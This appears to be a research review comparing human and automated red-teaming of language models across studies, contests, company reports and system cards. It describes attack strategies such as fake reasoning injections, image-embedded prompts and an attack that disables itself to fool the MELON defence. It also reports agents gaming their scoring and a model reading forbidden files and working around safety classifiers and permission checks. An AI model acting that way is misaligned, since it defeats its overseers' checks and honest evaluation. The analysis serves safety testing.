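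But people chose the categories in both projects. The 14 policies cover subjects such as violent crime, privacy, hate and elections, so the homework helper that agrees with pupils who defend a wrong answer would break none of them.

None of the projects tried to automate the threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change. The threat model depends on how people use the system, and an automated attacker can't work it out from the target model alone. When OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran an office vending machine, OpenAI supplied a description of the system, a simulation for practice and three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. GPT-Red achieved all three, but people had decided what would count as harm to a vending business.

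People need to check the judges even after the search has started. Yuan and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of five people on 88.5% of 200 responses to attacks, but it counted as successful a quarter of the responses that the majority considered failures. A search that maximises the judge's score can favour attacks that trigger such mistakes. For example, one of OpenAI's attackers faced a target that had been told not to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

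The agents in *Claudini* also exploited their scoring. After Claude Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements in one run, it made its attack strings longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. Its training score improved greatly, but its attacks did no better on new targets. GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the text it was supposed to make the model produce into its own starting input. The rules permitted this, but the copying didn't improve the search algorithm, so the researchers told the agent to stop.

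Starting strategies seem to be the easiest human contribution to reduce. AutoRedTeamer searches for recent papers on jailbreaking, rates how new each method is, writes code for the promising ones and tests the code before adding it to its library. It still relies on people to publish the ideas, but they no longer have to program each attack.

Jailbreak-Zero uses no list of strategies. For each harmful request, its attacker model wrote 1,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the 30 that worked best on small open models. At least one of the 30 succeeded for 99.5% of requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A hand-written list was therefore unnecessary for those targets. However, the attacker model's original training data presumably included text about jailbreaks, so it may still have drawn on human strategies.

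AgenticRed depended more on what people gave it. Within six generations, it produced an attack program that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. But when the researchers removed the stronger of its two starting designs, it stopped improving after the second generation. Even with both, the new designs resembled one another. In one series of ten generations, all ten designs used attack templates and recombined parts of old prompts, and eight screened out stock refusal phrases.

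*Claudini* includes the most direct test of how agents perform without earlier methods. The agents had to improve an algorithm for making a small model produce ten random tokens. Some runs began with a library of 33 published methods and their results, while others began with only GCG. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached.

| Starting material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
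| All 33 methods | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG only | 2.12 | 6.03 |

The strongest published human-designed method had a loss of 3.78 with its usual settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Without the library, Opus beat the first result but not the second. The agents still had internet access, and Opus found another published method online and downloaded a second model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The paper gives one best result for each agent and starting point, so luck may explain part of the gap. Newer models might also depend less on the library.

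With the library, the agents mainly combined existing methods and tuned them. That was enough to beat every earlier method in the comparison. On a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best tuned older one. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again.

The researchers think their setup may have held the agents back. An agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea and look at why it fails. The contest entrant who first got a shopping assistant to call the user by a random name was testing part of an idea in this way.

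## Direct comparisons of human and automated attackers

Four studies published between August 2024 and July 2026 give success rates for both people and automated attackers. People did better in the first and third, and automation in the second and fourth. Automated attackers improved a lot over those two years, but the reversals are due at least as much to how each study counted successes and what it let each side do.

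Li, Han and colleagues (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024) had people attack defended models by talking to them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025) analysed records from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared contest entrants with an evolutionary search. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

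| Comparison | People | Automation | What the rate counts | Choices tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Over 70% | Under 10% | Harmful requests | Strategy and wording |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5% | Challenges solved, per user | Mostly wording |
| Nasr and colleagues | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Scenarios | Strategy and wording |
| OpenAI | 13% | 84% | Scenarios, though the human figure may be an average over attacks | Strategy and wording |

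In all four comparisons, the goal was fixed in advance, so none tests whether people are better than automated attackers at choosing which harm to look for.

### Conversations against single messages

In 2024 developers often tested new defences with automated attacks that sent a single message, and several reported that fewer than 10% of these attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues gave human red teamers harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and let them hold multi-message conversations with the defended models. The red teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The researchers published 537 of the jailbreaks, which contain 2,912 attacker messages, about five each.

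The people therefore had two advantages over the programs. They could use their judgement, and they could start with a harmless message, read the reply and work towards the request. A fair test of judgement would have needed either a program that could hold a conversation or people limited to one message.

Later results suggest that the automated attackers of 2024 were simply weak. One of the defences in Li and colleagues' study, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to resist harmful requests using examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning. For each HarmBench request, this attacker wrote a text, received the reply and a score, and revised the text over five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions, learning from the results, and succeeded on 100% of requests without needing a conversation. The researchers did give it unusual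 help by describing the defence to it and basing part of its score on the probabilities the target assigned to harmful words.

Automated attackers can now spread an attack over several messages too. Song and colleagues' attacker came close to the human figure from 2024, with a 66.7% success rate on the first try, although it faced different targets and wrote all its messages before seeing any replies. GPT-Red can hold a conversation, but OpenAI trained it less on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that the defences of 2024 were weaker than their developers believed, but it does little to show that people are better at conversational attacks than today's programs.

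### Crucible's users chose their own method

In most Crucible challenges, a model is meant to keep a piece of text secret and the user has to get it out. Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible, recorded 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat page or send messages from their own programs, for which Dreadnode supplied sample code.

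Mulla and colleagues had to work out afterwards who had used a program. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases, they trained a classifier and then had two language models read the suspicious sessions. They grouped the sessions by user and challenge, and counted a user's work on a challenge as automated if any session in the group was. By this count, users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

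The researchers give the share of automation as 5.2%, calling it a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another. It seems to be the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation, because the users listed for each challenge add up to 6,627 pairs, and 347 of these involved automation. The share of attacks must have been much higher, because the most active user alone made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, almost certainly with a program.

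The larger problem is that users chose their own method. Writing a program takes skill and commitment, so the people who did it were probably already better attackers. Half the users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved anything. Someone who typed three messages and left counted as a manual failure, but few people would write a program and then give up after three messages. The labelling rules make this worse because they define automation partly by a high number of attempts.

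Users who automated may also have faced harder challenges, since, as Mulla and colleagues point out, nobody bothers to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. A rough estimate from their figures for each challenge suggests that manual users would have succeeded about 48% of the time on the same mix of challenges as the automated users, almost exactly their actual rate. Two challenges affect this estimate a lot because nobody solved them by hand, though only about 20 users tried. Leaving those two out reduces automation's lead from 22 percentage points to about 18. The choice of challenge therefore explains little of the gap, and differences in skill and persistence could still explain much of it.

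Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes from first attempt to success, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. That is nearly eight times as fast, though the researchers also report a figure of 5.2 times. The comparison favours manual attacks because people who succeeded quickly by hand had no reason to write a program. The times also include breaks, some of which were probably spent writing code.

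Two of the published attacks show how human and automated attackers differ in style. In one, a user asked the model to make up a riddle and write out only its answer, which was the secret. This took 12 attempts. In the other, a program tried to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table. It kept varying its requests and succeeded on the 614th, which misspelled the table's name. The riddle looks like intuition about strategy, although disguising a request as a game was an old idea. Few people would have had the patience to send 614 requests.

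Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic searching and people suit creative problems, but their own timings don't fit this well. On one challenge they class as systematic exploration, manual users took 3.9 minutes and automated users took 25.8.

People presumably chose most of the strategies on Crucible and wrote the programs that tried the variations, so it didn't really compare people with machines. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. The gap doesn't mean human involvement did harm, because some users probably turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would put more of the difficult cases in the mixed group. The study does suggest that a person with a program often gets further than a person without one.

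### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences. They used both a public contest and a search program against most of the defences that protect agents. The contest drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the program both attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat and travel jobs. In one task, a user asks who is taking part in a calendar event, and the attacker must plant text in the event that makes the agent email a stranger.

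The search kept a grid of its best attacks, sorted by length and diversity. In each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read some past attempts with their results and wrote eight new ones. Another model rated each result from 1 to 10, so the search could distinguish attacks that nearly worked from other failures. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

Human attackers and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios, each with a particular task, model and defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, or about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two.

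A large crowd can get a perfect result even if its members are poor attackers. If 200 people attack a scenario, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. At least one person therefore succeeds about 98% of the time.

Independence matters a great deal here. The table shows three crowds of 200 in which the average person's chance of success is always 2%.

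| Assumption | Chance that somebody succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone has a 2% chance in every scenario, independently | 98% |
| Everyone has a 4% chance in half of the scenarios and none in the rest | 50% |
| Everyone copies one of ten attacks, each with a 2% chance of working | 18% |

In the second row, nobody can succeed at half of the scenarios, so a larger crowd wouldn't help. In the third, the 200 people have only ten ideas between them. Real contests probably have both problems to some degree, since jailbreakers copy one another and some scenarios are much harder than others.

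A crowd could also reach 98% with 199 people who never succeed and one who nearly always does. The pooled figure can't distinguish that crowd from the 200 weak attackers in the first row. The best individual's 75% is useful because it shows that at least one person was a strong attacker, though picking the best of three slightly overstates people's skill.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the search had, in effect, only one try at each scenario, while up to about 500 people worked on it independently. Their comparison by number of queries has the same problem, because a limit of 50 queries applies to each person, so 300 people could make 15,000. The researchers think restarting the search would help a lot, because its results varied from run to run and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. If a fresh run had a 20% chance of success in each of the nine scenarios that the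 search lost, ten more runs per scenario would be expected to break about eight of them. A fairer comparison would use as many runs as people.

Other differences favoured one side or the other:

- Entrants didn't know that a defence might be present. The search received the alarms and confidence scores of the defences that work by detecting attacks.
- Entrants earned more points for shorter attacks, and whoever found the shortest one in a challenge won $200. They therefore had reason to keep trimming an attack that already worked instead of moving on to an unbroken scenario.
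- To score, entrants had to let the agent finish the user's task as well. The search only had to achieve the attacker's goal, although the researchers applied this easier standard to both sides when they compared them.

Information about the defence can make a large difference to an automated search. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON assumes that the text contained an attack. Without any information about how MELON works, the search beat it in 76% of cases on one model. When the researchers gave the search full details of the defence, it quickly found the idea of an attack that switches itself off when the agent is summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. A program can therefore choose a suitable strategy by itself if it is given details of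 the defence.

The contest's success rates per submission are also hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting, a defence that marks out the text the agent should trust, and only 28.8% succeeded without it. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because they used on one what they had learned from the other. Spotlighting itself is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack.

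Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies "at a glance" in the search's attacks, only familiar ones such as encodings, other languages and fake system logs. This suggests that the search broke 20 scenarios by finding good wordings for known ideas. It doesn't show that people were more original, because they don't give a similar assessment of the human attacks.

### GPT-Red and the 13% figure

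The most striking result for automation came nine months later from a team at OpenAI that included Nasr. OpenAI took scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, removed the attacks that people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red could try drafts on the target before submitting. It had trained on different scenarios and goals, so it couldn't reuse memorised answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

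It is unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while its paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. If people made eight attacks on each scenario and one of the eight worked each time, the average over attacks would be 12.5%, even though people had broken every scenario.

Data from the original contest suggest that 13% can't be the share of scenarios that entrants collectively broke. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues compiled contains 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. The attacks must therefore come from at least 13 scenarios, which is 32% of all 41. The true share was probably higher, because entrants could attack GPT-5.1 only in the second of the contest's two main waves. If that wave contained half of the 37 main scenarios, they broke at least 70% of those open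 to them. On that measure, GPT-Red's lead over the crowd would be fairly small.

The results for GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made GPT-Red, also suggest that the human figure describes a typical attack. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tries, and also tended to use more of them. So part of the gap between 13% and 84% comes from comparing a typical human attack with one that a program had already tested and revised. Entrants also tested and revised their attacks, but the human figure is an average over those attacks, not a measure of whether each entrant eventually found a good one.

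GPT-Red also had far more practice than the entrants. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its main models, and it trained against many of the company's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The entrants got access to GPT-5.1 late, under a made-up name, and could attack a dozen other models instead. OpenAI also ran the test on its own copy of the Arena, where small differences in the settings or the judge could have affected the results.

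The result still matters, because developers would have good reason to use a single program if it did about as well as hundreds of people competing for prizes. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-Red beats the typical entrant in scenarios like these, but it is still unknown whether it beats the best ones. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how many scenarios people broke on GPT-5.1 and how many attempts people and GPT-Red each made.

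The 84% also applies only to a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of attempts in the same scenarios. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the Arena on GPT-5.6. None of them worked, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. But those attacks were months old, and the attackers couldn't adapt them to the new model. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that defences that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks failed against attackers who adapted. Having a new group of people attack GPT-5.6 would be a much better test of whether GPT-Red had found the weaknesses that people would find.

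### Who found "Fake Chain-of-Thought"?

Success rates don't show whether a program can find a strategy that people haven't. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering the fake reasoning attack, which it calls Fake Chain-of-Thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The OpenAI researchers write that the attack was "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and that academic researchers discovered it at about the same time.

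Human contestants used a strategy of the same name, which was the most successful in the Arena, at 4.3%. Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 attempts that used it. OpenAI dates that contest to the last quarter of 2025 but doesn't date GPT-Red's discovery in its announcement, so which came first is unclear. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes a red teamer trained by reinforcement learning, but this may not have been an early GPT-Red. People almost certainly had the general strategy first, though, because entrants in the agent challenge of spring 2025 were already using fake reasoning.

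The attacks may still have differed in important ways. OpenAI's statement is about direct injections, while the Arena had only indirect ones. The Arena's organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, so entrants were often imitating reasoning that the target wasn't producing. Dziemian and colleagues found that fake reasoning transferred slightly less well between models than some other strategies, and suggest this may be because the expected format differs between models.

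If so, GPT-Red had an advantage. It began as a copy of an OpenAI model, so it probably reasons in much the same style as its targets, and during training it could sometimes study everything a target did after reading an attack. Companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from the public, so a human attacker has to guess what it looks like. GPT-Red's published examples reproduce the clipped, note-like style of the targets' own reasoning. An entrant might have had the same idea but been unable to carry it out nearly as well.

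The success rates can't show whether human or automated attackers are more effective. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but it collected them from a training run that specialised in strong ones. The Arena's 4.3% covers every attempt, strong or weak, on 13 models, and an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success.

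A better test would be to train one copy of a model to resist only GPT-Red's fake reasoning and another to resist only the entrants' fake reasoning. If each copy then resisted both kinds of attack, GPT-Red had probably rediscovered a human strategy and worded it better. If either copy remained vulnerable to the kind it wasn't trained to resist, the two kinds exploit different weaknesses despite sharing a name.

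## What human testers found in companies' own red-team reports

AI companies pay outside testers partly to notice harms that nobody has listed. None of the four head-to-head comparisons tested this ability. In some reports, companies credit testers with specific discoveries, but they don't compare the testers with an automated attacker on the same task. Readers therefore have to consider, for each discovery, whether an automated attacker of the time could have made it. The attacker would have needed a way to trigger the flaw and a judge that recognised it.

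### A copied voice and other findings at OpenAI

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes some of what they found. For example, GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

Most automated attackers in 2024 wrote text and had a judge read the reply. Such a judge would have missed GPT-4o's voice imitation, because a reply in the wrong voice can consist of harmless words. But GPT-4o had preset voices, and a program that compared every reply with them would have caught the imitation even if its designers had never imagined it. OpenAI later built tests of this kind. An automated tester therefore lacked only a fairly simple check, though someone had to realise that voices needed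 checking.

Testers of the DALL-E systems found that they could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like what is forbidden. Volunteers in Adversarial Nibbler did something similar when they asked for ketchup to get pictures of blood. OpenAI had already listed sexually explicit pictures as a harm, and the testers contributed a strategy for producing them. A language model that suggested lookalikes, paired with a classifier that checked the pictures, could probably have found some of the same prompts, but someone would have had to think of using lookalikes or give the program enough freedom to find them by chance.

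Human testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64. Of the findings in these reports, people were least necessary for this one, because a short script could have tried every common encoding in an afternoon. Human judgement mattered more in seeing why the ability was worth studying. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it.

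Human testers with open-ended instructions found weaknesses in DALL-E 3 involving misleading images, explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this approach because outside testing is slow and expensive, while a company can cheaply repeat an automated test on the next model.

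### Microsoft's case studies

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) present five case studies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They didn't test whether a program could have done the same work, so the last column of the table is only an estimate.

| Case | What the team found or tested | Could a program have done it in 2024? |
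| --- | --- | --- |
| Text on a picture | A model that usually refused typed requests often complied when they appeared on an image | Yes, by turning its prompts into images |
| Voice scam | A jailbroken model could run a spoken scam when connected to speech software | Doubtful, because someone had to design the whole scam |
| User in distress | How a chatbot replies to people who are grieving or thinking of self-harm | It could have held the conversations but not reliably judged them |
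| Gender bias | How an image generator depicts people such as bosses and secretaries | Mostly, once someone had chosen the prompts |
| Outdated video software | A crafted upload could give an attacker access to internal systems | Yes, with an ordinary security scanner |

The team had suitable tools for the first case. Its open-source toolkit, PyRIT, can convert prompts into other forms, run automated attackers such as PAIR and TAP, and score the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with a major shift from fully manual to software-assisted testing.

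A program could also have done most of the gender bias test. The team asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying genders, then generated 50 pictures for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. Choosing a secretary and a boss required some knowledge of office stereotypes, but not much.

For the distress case, testers played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. A chatbot could have played these parts too, but an automated attacker had no reliable score to guide it, because Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one.

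An operation the report mentions only briefly is better evidence of human skill. Testers used prompts in languages with little text online to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used a handwritten indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The first step caused no harm, so an automated attacker scored only on harmful output would not have been rewarded for it, but a person could see what it made possible.

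Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the damage a product could do where people will use it, then work back to the attacks that could cause it. The same model is more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping with short stories. They also think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. Acting on either point requires someone who understands how people use the product, though a person doesn't have to write the attacks.

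The report's case for human judges is strong in specialised fields. Language models could recognise hate speech or explicit content well enough, but the team needed specialists to assess some replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for specialists to grow, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues go further, claiming that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with AI. They suggest that testers ask themselves whether a reply makes them uncomfortable. That could help testers notice a harm they can't name, but the paper gives no example of this happening.

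### Paid attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, which are programs separate from its models that look for signs of misuse. It introduced its "constitutional classifiers" with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after thousands of hours of red teaming. Attackers in these tests look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field.

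Anthropic ran another bounty before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" and that outside red-teaming organisations then also failed to find one.

Even if testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, attackers may still find some after release. Suppose attackers find one every *H* hours on average, at random. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000/*H*). If *H* is 333, that chance is 5%, so a clean result makes a rate that high unlikely. If *H* is 1,000, it is 37%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. At that rate, 1,000 users who each spent ten hours attacking the released model would find about ten on average. This calculation is only a rough guide because real attackers differ in skill and copy one another.

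A jailbreak technique became known after release and prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. The technique may not have been universal, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the bounty result.

The bounty also can't show whether people were better attackers than programs. According to SC Media, Anthropic had trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks from its "internal automated red-teamers", so bounty hunters who attacked those classifiers had to find something that the classifiers hadn't already learned to block from the programs' attacks. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours might mean that people had little to add, or that they needed more time.

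### Who does what in recent system cards

Companies publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, that it ran most of the tests in-house. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and only vetted users can use it.

Anthropic relies heavily on automation to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as misleading users or cooperating with misuse. Its "automated behavioral audit" lets it compare each model with earlier ones, and its system card has a section on the audit's possible blind spots. The card also has regular sections on self-harm and disordered eating. Testing for such harms has become routine since 2024, when Microsoft was still working out how to judge conversations about mental health.

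Crowdworkers still do some of the adversarial testing, and outside evaluators receive versions of the model with and without its safety training. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside Anthropic also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish users' tasks. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored replies. Finding behaviour this rare takes either a very large sample or a good idea of what provokes it.

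To test for biological weapons risk, experts try to use the model and other people grade their work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the card for the November model. Of 32 participants in two exercises, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. This kind of test is hard to automate because it measures what a person can do with the model's help. Mowshowitz still doubts that it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

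Prompt injection testing uses both people and programs. One of Anthropic's cards groups a live bug bounty with tests of coding, computer use and browser use, all of which deal with attackers who adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though that doesn't rule out rarer failures.

A card can also show where a model got worse, at least in the categories the company chose to test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports better results in long conversations about biological weapons but worse results for surveillance and influence operations.

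In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what OpenAI and Google had disclosed in their models' system cards. It noted that GPT-5's card described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, an average of about 12 hours each. The later card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores but not how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to attacks than earlier models but didn't give absolute success rates. OpenAI has since begun using GPT-Red for much of its search for prompt injections.

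On this evidence, programs do most of the repetitive testing, and companies still use people to judge specialised answers, look for unfamiliar problems and attack the finished safeguards.

### What company reports leave out

The way companies divide work between human testers and automated tools doesn't prove that each is doing what it does best. They may keep human testers because outsiders add credibility, or because nobody has tried to automate the testers' work. Ahmad and colleagues list trust in the results among the benefits of outside testing.

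Companies also choose which discoveries to publish. Microsoft's five case studies come from more than 80 operations, and nobody outside the company can tell how typical they are. Companies have more reason to publish a flaw that they found and fixed before launch than one that their testers missed or that they decided not to fix. They also set the scope of the tests, so some problems could not have appeared in a report.

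Even the published cases rarely include an account of how the discovery happened. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with finding GPT-4o's voice imitation, but they don't say whether a tester was looking for it, how long it took or how many others had used the model without noticing. If a tester came across it by accident, the discovery shows the value of using the product rather than of intuition about where to look.

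The biggest gap in these reports is that they lack a comparison group. Even without running a full comparison, companies could record whether a person or a program first found each serious flaw, and after how many attempts. They could do this without publishing the attacks.

### FAR.AI's outside check

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, gave models from four companies the same test in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, code repositories and forums. Twenty-three were core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the rest were additions such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations. Both sets used the core strategies about equally.

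The attacks were used to request help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Attacks that did badly on the first 8 or the next 24 requests in an area were eliminated. The rest were tested on 72 requests, and an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
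| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attack chosen by the expert was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini. This is one of the clearest measurements of how much an experienced tester's judgement helps. Many of the 385 successful attacks share components, so they aren't all separate flaws, and a single fix might stop a large number of them.

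The expert also succeeded in much the same places as the random program. Across ten combinations of model and subject area, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but didn't uncover different ones. The design made that likely, since both used the same harms and components.

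Much of the expert's advantage could probably be written down as rules. The five components that the expert favoured most, compared with the random program, all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. A program could work this out from the first thousand results and choose its next attacks accordingly. Timm and colleagues didn't include such a program, so they showed that experience beats random choice, but not whether it beats a program that learns from its results.

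The judge also affects the counts. Timm and colleagues used three automated checks and compared them with human labels on 600 replies. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, including about a third of those in biology. If the judge missed a third of successes for every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would average about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because ten expert attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the drop to zero for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of better safeguards than it seems.

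FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, it estimates more than $14,000, if one exists. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack works in every area tested. That overstates the result, because the technical report requires success in only one area, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one.

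For common attacks, the leaderboard supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about their safeguards. Its Fable 5 tests ran about two weeks after news of Anthropic's new classifier, so they can't show how the original release would have done. The leaderboard also left out attackers that revise an attack after seeing the target's reply. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes this as a deliberate choice not to run the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues write that these automated attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They left them out because running a separate search for so many requests would have cost too much, and they plan to add them in a later version.

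## How organisations decide which harms to test

FAR.AI's leaderboard compared models on requests for help with weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A model could rank first and still give children dangerous medical advice, because the leaderboard didn't test medical advice. Every organisation that tests a model draws up a similar list of harms. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful. OpenAI has described at least the procedure it uses to decide.

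### OpenAI's procedure

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI begins with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong, who might cause it and which possibilities matter most. Staff do this before recruiting any testers. They consider early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, subjects on which earlier models broke company policy, and how people are likely to use the product.

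They then choose areas to test. Ideally, each area comes with a question about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". The paper's examples include natural sciences, cybersecurity, privacy, medicine, law and elections. For medicine, one question is whether the model invents citations. For violence and self-harm, the sample question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support them. A tester who took that literally would look for forbidden answers, and might never try a long conversation in the role of an unhappy user who asks for nothing forbidden. Ahmad and colleagues call the questions illustrative and want testers to help shape them.

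The areas an organisation chooses to test determine who does the testing. A company that has settled on chemistry will look for chemists. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. Gillespie and colleagues say that the 50 or so outside experts who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

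OpenAI next decides which version of the model the testers will get. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do but may behave quite differently from the finished product. A later version lets testers attack the safeguards. The released product is the most realistic target, but by then the public is using it too. Access also limits which harms testers can find, because someone with only a chat window can't discover what the model would do with an email account.

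Finally, the instructions and the interface affect what testers probe. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about unfamiliar risks, and more structured ones when it has already chosen the subjects and threat models. Testers who can connect their own programs to the model can send thousands of messages, while a form for labelling replies steers testers towards particular tasks. The simulation with 45 sets of instructions suggested that wording can matter too.

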